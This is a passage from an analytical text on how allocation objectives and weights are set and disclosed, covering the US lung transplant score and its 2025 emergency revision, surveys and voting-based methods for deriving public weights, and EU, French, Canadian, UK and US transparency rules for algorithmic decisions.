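The committee and the community both wanted proximity to count for much less than its inferred weight. They disagreed more about how to weigh urgency against survival after the transplant. The committee put far more weight on urgency, while the community weighted the two about equally. When asked to divide 100 per cent between them, members of the general public gave urgency 36 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the existing medical score.

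The community column counts six demographic groups equally, so hospital staff could not outvote everyone else, but it doesn't show how the groups differed. People who worked for organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, valued placement efficiency more than any other group. These organizations' departures from the list later led to the emergency change to the score.

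Participants in the exercise judged only how important each attribute was. The committee was working separately on the scales that turn an attribute into points, so someone who gave placement efficiency a weight of 10 per cent could not know how many of those points a hospital 1,000 miles away would lose.

### The score adopted in 2023

Before the network fixed the weights, a group at MIT that included Dimitris Bertsimas, who also worked on Boston's school timetable, combined simulation with machine learning to predict the effects of many possible sets of weights on patients. Policymakers could then compare expected deaths on the waiting list, travel distances and access for different groups, as they could with a Pareto frontier. The network adopted a weight of 25 per cent on survival after a transplant, which was higher than either the committee or the community had given it in 2020, so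 it did not just average their answers.

The result is a composite score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas. Points for urgency were

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days the patient would be expected to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient expected to live 330 days gets 0.4 points, one expected to live 180 days gets 4.3, and one expected to live 30 days gets 18.9. The formula thus keeps most of its points for people close to death. Points for survival after a transplant rise evenly instead, with 5 points for each expected year of life up to five years. The two attributes have the same weight, but an extra day of expected life has a very different effect in each.

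Early evidence on the new system was mostly favourable. Research presented at a 2025 conference, and covered in ConsultantLive's *Lung transplant waitlist outcomes improved after 2023 allocation system change*, found better waiting-list outcomes, especially for the sickest patients. A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports that access appeared to improve for short patients, women and some patients with antibodies. It also found that lungs travelled farther and that people with blood type O remained at a disadvantage. These are comparisons over time, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the difference.

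### The blood-type correction

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any type. The old rules protected type O patients by giving priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor. The new score dropped that rule and instead gave more points to patients who could accept lungs from fewer donors.

Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution but commented in a personal capacity, wrote that transplant rates for type O patients then fell significantly. He attributed the fall to the end of priority for identical blood types and said the simulations had underestimated this effect. The network confirms that it changed the blood-type points in September 2023 and was trying to address inequities in access for type O patients.

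The 2021 study contained a clue to this problem, since it had valued an identical blood type as equal to 288 miles of distance. But blood type received only 5 per cent in the study's ranking by importance, because distances of thousands of miles dominated the total.

The correction left the weight on blood type at 5 per cent but changed the scale, so that type O patients received all 5 points, type B patients 2.24, type A patients 0.30 and type AB patients none. The published percentages did not reflect this change.

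### The emergency change

Organ procurement organizations sometimes skip patients on the list when they fear losing an organ while hospitals consider offers. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that this had become more common after the composite score was introduced. An HRSA representative said about 15 per cent of lungs bypassed the list in 2024, so the published weights did not determine who received them.

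The network's Board asked the lung committee for a proposal. At the committee's meeting on 13 November, participants disagreed about the proposal's purpose (OPTN, 2025). The chair repeated that the committee would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list, which made mortality a constraint. HRSA's representative said that the purpose was to comply with federal transplant law, and that the committee could offset any projected deaths by adjusting the urgency scale or reviewing the policy within two months. A committee member suggested enforcing the existing rules instead.

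The researchers could not simulate whether a new score would make organizations follow the list, because that depended on how people would behave. The committee used the number of different transplant centres among the first 25 patients and the distance lungs travelled as proxies for logistical difficulty. It considered making points fall more steeply with distance and raising the weight on placement efficiency by reducing the other weights in proportion.

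In simulations reported in the minutes for 17 November (OPTN, 2025), the option the Board later chose reduced the median number of centres among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14 and cut the distance lungs travelled by about 100 miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Short patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates, might have lost a little more access.

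One member doubted that fewer centres would save much time. After the first hour, a centre gets 30 minutes to consider each of its patients, even if several are on the list. The member estimated that working through the first 20 patients could take at least 11 hours, however close together the centres were.

As part of its case, HRSA noted that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 policy had changed allocation the most, and less in the West, where little had changed. This is better evidence than a national trend, but other differences between the regions could also explain it. Members pointed out that compliance had improved in the previous two months without any change to the score.

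All 12 members who voted on 17 November chose to leave the score unchanged and monitor it. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose a 15 per cent weight on placement efficiency with a steeper distance scale, and three abstained.

OPTN (2025) reports that at the Board meeting three days later, the committee's chair explained its objections and said that departures from the list had fallen almost to their level before the composite score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once people were no longer watching, and whether settling the matter would let work resume on similar scores for other organs. The Board approved the change 30 to 2 as an emergency action, which allowed it to seek public comment afterwards. The Executive Committee's February minutes (OPTN 2026) describe the Board's action as a response to an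 HRSA directive.

### A larger change than five points

The change raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent of the score and multiplied every other weight by 85/90. The weights on urgency and on survival after a transplant each fell from 25 to 23.61 per cent, the weight on biology fell from 15 to 14.17, and the combined weight for children and past donors fell from 25 to 23.61.

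Scaling everything equally cut the points for type O patients from 5 to 4.72, two years after the network had changed the blood-type scale to help them. Equal scaling looks neutral because it keeps the ratios among the other attributes the same. The Board could instead have taken all five points from one attribute. An attendee at the committee's 13 November meeting had suggested taking them from survival after a transplant, because that would probably not affect deaths on the waiting list.

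For many patients, the new distance scale matters more than the new weight. The table compares the old and new formulas at different distances between the donor's hospital and the patient's.

| Distance in nautical miles | Points before the change (maximum 10) | Points after the change (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 8.25 |
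| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |
| 1,500 | 5.51 | 3.30 |

A patient 1,000 miles away received about 1.25 fewer points than a patient 400 miles away under the old formula, and receives 9 fewer under the new one. If the Board had raised the weight but kept the old scale, the difference would have been about 1.9 points.

Suppose the two patients differ only in urgency and distance, and the nearer one could expect to live for 330 days of the next year without a transplant. Under the old formula, the farther patient came first if she could expect to live less than about 258 days. With the higher weight alone, the limit would have been about 231 days. With the new distance scale as well, it is about 98 days.

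The simulated effect on total deaths was small because most pairs of patients do not differ in this way. The committee's vice chair had nevertheless warned that changing the distance scale could bring back something like the old zones. The new formula is nearly flat between 100 and 400 miles and then drops steeply, although a sick enough patient can still overcome the drop.

The Board's resolution gives the new weight of 15 per cent but refers to the distance scale only as "the approved rating scale"; the formula is in the full policy document. OPTN's consultation page, also titled *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, shows the old and new weights side by side and mentions a new scale, but readers must open the full proposal to see how steep it is.

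### Objections and the official record

The change took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN (2026) reports that the Board's president announced the public comment period at its meeting on 21 May. Patients and doctors had already begun to organize against the policy. In a February letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups complained that the Board had acted without clear public communication and despite the lung committee's unanimous opposition.

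Official records largely support the claim that the committee was unanimous. The committee's minutes list 16 members as present on 17 November but record only 12 votes, all against changing the score. The Board's minutes record that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system. In the second vote, nine members chose the option the Board later adopted, but only as a fallback.

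Critics also said that there had been no emergency, since the network took more than five months to put the change into effect. The dates support this. HRSA and the Board could reply that skipping patients was a continuing breach of the rules, and that the network needed the time to update the system. That would be a reason to act soon, but it would not explain why the public could not comment during those five months.

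Some comments misdescribed the change. The directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida wrote that the Board had taken five points from medical urgency. It had taken 1.39 points from urgency and the rest from the other attributes. They also argued that older patients with scarred lungs, who can deteriorate quickly, might lose offers from distant donors. That concern does not depend on the mistake, because the steeper distance scale affects anyone who needs lungs from far away. The directors added that centres unwilling to travel can already filter out distant offers.

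Sinha suggested that if the Board kept the 15 per cent weight, it should take all five points from children, cutting their priority from 20 points to 15. He argued that no adult could overcome even a 15-point advantage. The formulas do not support this, because urgency alone was worth up to 25 points before the change, so an adult close to death could overtake a teenager in stable condition. His broader objection was that nobody had modelled the combined effect of three successive changes to blood-type priority.

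An anonymous transplant doctor wrote that departures from the list had already fallen back to their earlier level before the change, and that this showed the committee had been right to prefer enforcement. The Board's minutes confirm most of the fall but not its cause. Enforcement, publicity and better staffing at procurement organizations could all have contributed.

Most of the comments came from people who opposed the change strongly enough to write. The Lung Transplant Foundation also worked with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation to amplify its advocacy about the change. This is evidence of organized opposition, but it cannot show how patients in general would weigh distance against urgency.

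### Who could use the published weights

Because the score was published, the committee could compare named options, patients could see which attributes lost points, and Sinha could propose a different way to offset the same increase. Under the old rules, critics could object that a boundary was in the wrong place, but they had to infer how much distance counted relative to medical need. The 2021 study gave them an estimate, but it was based on a trade-off that was not part of those rules.

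Even with published weights, the Board could overrule its specialist committee, and it did so openly, with recorded votes. Responsibility is less clear than it appears from those records. HRSA pressed for the change, the Board approved it, and the committee had to supply a fallback option that it did not recommend, so a patient who lost a place on the list could reasonably blame any of the three.

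It will also be hard to tell whether the change worked. The network plans to compare results across five periods, including one that began in August 2025, when attention to skipped patients increased. Compliance improved during that period, before the new score took effect, so good compliance afterwards would not prove that the score helped. Deaths on the waiting list are uncommon, so a small increase may take a long time to detect. At the 17 November meeting, a representative of the national transplant registry warned that patients might also become sicker before their transplants, which a count of waiting-list deaths could miss.

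In June 2026 a Board member asked for data on departures from the list for each organ, partly to judge the lung change. According to OPTN (2026), HRSA was still developing a way to report these departures. The emergency amendment will expire in May 2027, 12 months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments. If it expires, the weight on placement efficiency will return to 10 per cent and the earlier distance formula will apply again.

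## Asking the public for the weights

Before adopting its lung score, the US transplant network used the Analytic Hierarchy Process to ask patients and professionals what mattered most to them. Other researchers have surveyed the general public, combined individuals' judgements into one rule, and trained software to win people's votes.

These methods also infer an objective, since an analyst has to fit a model to people's answers and allow for mistakes. But people give the answers for this purpose, and the analyst can choose questions that separate one value from another. For example, a survey can state how much each person would gain, which past decisions usually leave unclear, and ask only whose gain matters more. However, respondents usually lose nothing by answering carelessly.

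### A survey of the UK public

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) estimated how much priority the British public would give to people with low wellbeing. They measured wellbeing by life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,068 adults for them in August 2025, using a sample that matched the UK population by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity.

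Respondents first rated their own lives and saw how the population had answered. They then judged how important it was to help someone move up one point from different starting levels. The researchers set the value of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated every higher step from 0 to 100. The table compares the median answers with a formula the researchers used to summarize them.

| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
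|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Formula, with the first step set at 100 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |

The formula for social welfare is

S = (U₁^(1−α) + U₂^(1−α) + … + Uₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

where U is each person's life satisfaction and α (alpha) measures aversion to inequality. A small gain to someone counts in proportion to U^(−α). For a fixed population, the formula ranks policies in the same order as a power mean with p equal to 1 − α, so an α of 0 counts all gains equally and a higher α favours the least satisfied. Layard and Oparina estimated α at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. A gain to someone at level 4 then counts about 72 per cent as much as the same gain to someone at level 2.

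This number complements the Green Book's elasticity of 1.3, which describes how the value of extra money falls as income rises. An analyst could use the elasticity to work out how much wellbeing a grant adds, then use α to decide how much that added wellbeing counts. According to Layard and Oparina, current evaluations usually give a gain in wellbeing the same value whoever receives it.

They give an example with two policies that cost the same. One moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. At the median weights of 100 and 50, the first is worth 100,000 and the second 75,000. Under the formula, the two policies are equally good when α is about 0.29, so people who disagree about whether α should be 0.4 or 0.6 would still both choose the first.

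### How far the answer depends on the question

Respondents could not give any step more than 100, so anyone who thought that helping happier people was more important than moving someone from 2 to 3 could not say so. The researchers left the fixed first step out of their main estimate, but the cap still applied to the other answers.

About 21 per cent of respondents said the questions did not make sense at all. Their answers imply an α of −0.10, which is close to treating all gains equally, while people who said the questions made complete sense had an α of 0.61. Those who struggled tended to give the same number for every step, so Layard and Oparina suggest that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. Leaving out the confused respondents would give better-educated people more influence over the result, because they found the questions clearer.

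A single number also hides disagreement between groups. The estimate was 0.55 for people aged 18 to 34 and 0.36 for those aged 55 and over. It was 0.14 for people who rated their lives at 10, low enough to reverse the choice between the two policies in the example. Estimates did not differ significantly among the four UK nations.

Asking a different kind of question can change the weights much more. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and co-authors, who asked 300 UK adults to choose between a guaranteed level of life satisfaction and a gamble between a higher and a lower one. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 54 in the YouGov survey but only 2 to 13 in the gambles, depending on how the analyst combines people's answers. To make up for not moving 1,000 people from 2 to 4, an agency would have to move about 1,850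 people from 8 to 10 under the survey weights, and at least 7,800 under the gamble weights.

Studies of income inequality show a similar pattern. When people judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, their answers usually imply an α between 0.1 and 0.5. When they compare whole societies, their answers imply values from 1 to over 3. Surveying more people would not settle which question an agency should use. Choices between gambles may reflect people's dislike of risk as well as their views on inequality, and direct questions may encourage people to choose tidy, evenly spaced numbers.

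The survey provides a little evidence that people's answers are connected to their behaviour. People who said they had given money to charity had an α of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for those who had not, although volunteers and non-volunteers barely differed. In Mexico, residents' stated weights differed from those implied by PROGRESA's ranking. Because that ranking came from a government programme, the difference does not show whether residents would have followed their own answers if they had been handing out the money.

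### Models that vote on food donations

A service with a few groups of users can ask them for more than one number. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an allocation rule with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, the nonprofit's dispatchers choose an organization to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organizations got 70 per cent of the donations.

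The researchers began with factors that people connected with the service had mentioned in earlier interviews, such as travel time, poverty in the recipient's neighbourhood and the time since its last donation. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organizations should get a donation. A computer used these answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor.

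Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. They later saw how well their own rule and the model the computer had learned predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule. One man preferred his rule even though it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow principles rather than reactions to individual cases.

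When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organizations. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an organization no points for last place, one for second to last, and so on. On average, participants gave 46 per cent of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organizations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked organizations, with an explanation of each group's preferences, and makes the final choice.

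Suppose three food pantries are open. The staff's models all rank them A, C, B, and everyone else's rank them B, A, C.

| Pantry | Points from staff (46 votes) | Points from the others (54 votes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 54 | **146** |
| B | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| C | 46 | 0 | 46 |

A wins because nobody ranks it last, although most votes favour B over A. This can protect a minority from getting its worst option, but it also means the order of two pantries can depend on a third. If C closes for the day, B beats A by 54 points to 46, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

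Lee and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers' decisions | Voted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance between donor and recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

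The nonprofit had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but in this test it did not. The test was a simulation that accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organization accepted, but a real dispatcher may also find that no volunteer is free or that a pantry has no room that day. Choosing organizations at random would have spread donations even more equally, with a Gini index of 32, so the test supports the voted rule mainly because that rule also sent more food to poorer areas.

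Through the process, staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organizations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed. Participants said they trusted the rule more because so many people had contributed to it. But one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less once she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

How the researchers asked also influenced people's answers. When one staff member compared pairs of organizations, she thought about daily operations and put travel time first. When she wrote a scoring rule, she favoured organizations in poorer areas. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. An agency that wanted to change its habits might reasonably have preferred the model based on her scoring rule.

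Only 23 participants built models. All but one of the people who took part were white, and none were clients who ate the food. The researchers explained that the nonprofit did not have clients' contact details and that clients knew little about how it distributed donations, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. Those staff may know what clients need, but they also have an interest in how much food their own organization receives.

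Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system and to involve clients in a later version. Food-rescue software now does some of what they proposed. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge describes a feature of the Food Rescue Hero platform that suggests recipients partly according to how long they have waited since their last donation. She reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the platform introduced the feature. This is the platform's own figure, and she does not say that recipients or volunteers voted on the factors.

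### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Many kidney patients have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several combinations often tie for the most, so the algorithm has to choose among them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses public judgements to make that choice.

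The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and ten against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The instructions had used age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably increased its popularity.

They then turned the three characteristics into eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between every possible pair of patients. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to give each patient a score, p, so that the chance of someone choosing patient i over patient j is

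pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81 per cent of people would choose the healthy patient. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how strongly they feel, so the ratio between them does not show that people think the healthy patient's life is four times as important. If everyone had a very slight preference for the healthy patient, the ratio would be far larger than four.

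This is one reason Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that provide that number. It never gives up two older patients to save one younger one, a choice respondents had not considered.

In simulations of five years of matching, the original algorithm and the new one each found a transplant for about 62 per cent of pairs. The original treated all eight types of patient alike, while the new one matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. The new tie-breaking rule mostly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

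Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made little difference. This may not hold for a composite score such as the one used to allocate donor lungs in the US, where the size of each weight determines how much of one attribute it takes to make up for less of another.

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were online workers who had no medical advice on questions such as how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. The researchers would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to take part, but they note that medical training does not help anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

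### Training a rule to win votes

People may find it easier to judge the results of a rule than to assign weights to its parts. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained software to design a way of sharing money that people would vote for, without asking anyone for weights.

The study used an online game in which four players each receive some coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the players. Usually one player started each round with ten coins and the others with fewer. Suppose the rich player puts in five of her ten coins, and the other three have two coins each and put in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and three traditional rules would divide it as follows.

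| Rule | Basis of each player's payment | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule can discourage someone from contributing. With equal shares, players can keep their own coins and still receive a share of what everyone else contributes. Under the liberal egalitarian rule in this example, the rich player gets back only half of the five coins she puts in, so she may stop contributing, which leaves less for everyone.

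The researchers recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. Other software then tried different ways of dividing the fund and learned which ones won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the resulting method on new people, used those people's decisions to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the software's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a paid bonus game. The software's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian. When the poorer players had only two or four coins each, it won 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. The software's rule paid people largely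 according to the share of their own coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

These votes are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, because players had already played under both rules and could earn real money under the one chosen. Each rule's chance of being used again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference. But the players were strangers recruited online for a session of about half an hour. People might vote differently on taxes that affect their families for years.

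A majority vote also ignores how much people gain or lose. If everyone votes according to their own earnings, a rule that gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth would win three votes to one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest changing what the software maximizes to protect minorities. Somebody would then have to decide how much protection to give.

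In the game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed her money. The researchers also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When the players started with unequal amounts, this version paid mainly the poorer ones, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone had less to share. Overall, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the version trained on human behaviour. A minority that depends on public services but contributes little money to them would lack the rich player's bargaining power.

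### Who sets the questions

The public can answer only the questions it is asked. Freedman and colleagues used heavy drinking to represent unhealthy behaviour, and people might have been more forgiving of a poor diet. Lee and colleagues used only factors that participants had mentioned often and that had reliable data, so unrecorded needs could not affect the rule. They admit that their own views may have influenced how they interpreted the interviews.

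Kasy similarly argues that, in policy choices generally, deciding which options to consider sets the agenda and reflects what people can imagine as politically possible. In Pittsburgh, participants could decide which pantry should get a box of bread, but not whether hungry families would be better off with cash.

In their 2021 paper *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argued that checking whether an algorithm treats groups fairly leaves out the question of who chooses its objective. In his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy argues that in practice the people who control the data, computing power and expertise that AI requires make that choice. He wants the people affected by these systems to control the objectives democratically.

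By this standard, consultation can change an objective without changing who controls it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined official documents about Allegheny County's child-welfare screening tool. The documents list agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among the "external stakeholders". The study found no sign in them that officials had considered or rejected concerns that researchers later gathered from affected families.

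Some newer proposals let the public decide more. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for residents to divide a public budget. Before the algorithm runs, they vote online on how much of the money should follow individual votes for projects, how much should depend on projects' expected impact in different fields, and how much weight each field should get. The designers still choose the formula that uses these numbers. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute parts of an AI system could govern it together, perhaps with Borda voting as in Pittsburgh, but its researchers assembled and ran their own test systems centrally.

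There are practical arguments against giving the public control of every objective. The Pittsburgh project took up to five sessions with each participant, and eight of the 23 dropped out. Lee and colleagues think an organization can design a rule by itself when people already trust it and there is a legitimate measure of success, such as shorter drives. They recommend direct participation where trust is essential or where a community already governs itself. But an organization may not be the best judge of whether its own measure is legitimate.

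### A survey and an elected body

Ragnar Frisch wanted economists to interview politicians about their preferences because politicians had been elected to make such choices. Layard and Oparina asked the public instead. They consider the right degree of aversion to inequality an ethical question with no scientific answer, but think political decisions should take account of public beliefs. They used medians partly because of the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive.

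A survey has some advantages over an election or a consultation as a guide to weights. Voters choose between parties that differ on dozens of issues, so a government cannot tell from its victory how much priority voters want to give to the least satisfied people. A good survey sample also includes people who would never answer a consultation. The consultation replies about England's exam grades and the US lung score came mostly from people interested or angry enough to write.

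But respondents spend about ten minutes on the questions and never have to defend their answers. They do not hear from the people who would lose, and nobody can vote them out if the policy goes wrong. Members of a legislature can question witnesses, compare the policy with other uses of the money, and amend it when it produces unexpected results. They can also decide that some popular preferences should not influence a public decision. Respondents in the kidney study put heavy drinkers lower on the list, and a legislature could forbid hospitals to do that however many people agreed.

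Legislatures can neglect minorities too, and their members seldom see the weights inside the systems they fund. A parliament could debate the weights directly, using a survey as evidence. It might rule out certain attributes, have researchers ask the question in more than one way, and check which decisions change across the range of answers. In the example of the two policies, it would find that most estimates from the YouGov survey lead to the same choice, but that the most satisfied respondents would favor the other policy.

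Members would then vote on a figure and publish it. They might choose a different figure from the survey's, as the transplant network did with its weight on survival after a transplant, but voters would know whom to ask why.

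## Legal duties to state an objective, and checks on whether a system follows it

Most current rules require an agency or its supplier to describe what a system is for, but few require them to explain how it trades one goal against another. A parliament that debated a system's weights and published them would go beyond what current law requires.

The rules also differ in who gets the description. A regulator with the full technical file can inspect the objective in detail. Journalists and campaigners can use a public register to find out that a system exists. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to learn, in time to appeal, how the system treated her case.

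### The European Union's technical file

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most specific duty to state an objective. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets public benefits or a school place. The provider must draw up technical documentation before putting such a system on the market or into use. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. The provider must also describe how it labelled the training data, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and why its performance measures are suitable.

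A regulator who read such a file for the Santa Clara homelessness tool would learn that the tool predicts high public spending. The file would have to give the reasons for key design choices, but it would not have to show that spending was a better target than need. The annex requires a record only of trade-offs made in choosing technical ways to comply with the Act, and it does not require welfare weights.

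Under the AI Act's current definitions, a system may have "explicit or implicit objectives" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But many of the Act's duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Two benefit systems could have the same intended purpose and rank applicants in opposite orders.

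A public body is a provider too if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name, and it must then prepare the file itself. If it buys a finished product, it is a "deployer", and the supplier prepares the file.

The definition of an AI system also excludes some allocation rules. It requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs, so a points formula that officials wrote by hand may not qualify, even if it decides the same benefits as a machine-learning model. New York City had trouble with this boundary in 2018. According to Levy and colleagues, a task force on automated decision systems spent its first several months unable to agree on what it was studying, and asked whether an Excel spreadsheet counted.

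### When the European duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, so the EU postponed the rules in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that score benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

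The Act allows more time for systems already in use. If a city starts using a benefits model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the city and its supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether new weights would count as a significant change. The Act defines a related term, "substantial modification", by whether a change affects compliance or the intended purpose. A city could change the weights to give large families much less priority without affecting either.

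The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, provide simplified technical documentation. Many suppliers of local government software could qualify. The Commission has yet to design the form for this documentation, and its design will partly determine how much regulators learn about the objectives of these suppliers' systems.

### What other people can find out in Europe

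The technical file is for regulators. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The amendment requires the market surveillance authority to respond without undue delay and to ask the provider or deployer for the information where necessary.

Providers must enter a high-risk system's intended purpose in a public register, along with a brief description of its data and operating logic, and public bodies must register their use of it. But entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The amendment does not list registration among the postponed duties, but it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the register may contain little before December 2027.

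A provider can decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must still register the system, but the amendment removed the requirement to summarize its reasons in the public entry. A claimants' group, for example, can see that a supplier considers its benefits tool not high-risk, but can't see the supplier's reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

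Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They describe how they will use it, who may be affected, what could go wrong and how staff will oversee it. They then send the results to the regulator and enter a summary in the register. An agency could complete this assessment without deciding how many wrongful refusals it would accept to prevent one wrongful payment.

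The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a public body uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The provision on this right does not mention weights.

### France, Canada, Britain and the United States

Since 2017, French law has required an administrative decision about an individual to carry a notice if it is based on an algorithm. If the person asks, the agency must explain the algorithm's part in the decision, the data it used, and the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to that person's case. The agency can withhold legally protected secrets. Agencies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

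Suppose a French applicant for public housing learns that each child earned her 10 points and each month of waiting earned 2. She can check the arithmetic and see that one child counts as much as five months of waiting, a trade-off she can object to. She would learn much less from a machine-learning model's parameters, because they show what helps to predict the target, not what the agency values.

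Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system in one of four risk levels. Departments must give the people affected an explanation, which is more detailed at higher levels. They must also publish information on how well their systems meet programme objectives, which they can do only if somebody has defined those objectives clearly enough to measure.

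The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The record covers a tool's purpose, how staff use it and what data it needs. The requirement comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament, and most local councils may choose whether to follow the standard.

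In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Before using a "high-impact" system, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, an agency must assess the system's intended purpose and expected benefits. Senior officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum does not apply to state and local governments, which run most of the American systems described in earlier sections.

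| Rule | Government or regulator receives | Public receives | Person affected receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | What the system optimizes for, and the rights assessment | Intended purpose, brief logic, summary of the rights assessment | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request |
| French law | No separate file on the objective | Main rules of the algorithm | Parameters and, where appropriate, weights, on request |
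| Canadian directive | Impact assessment | Results of the impact assessment | An explanation of the decision |
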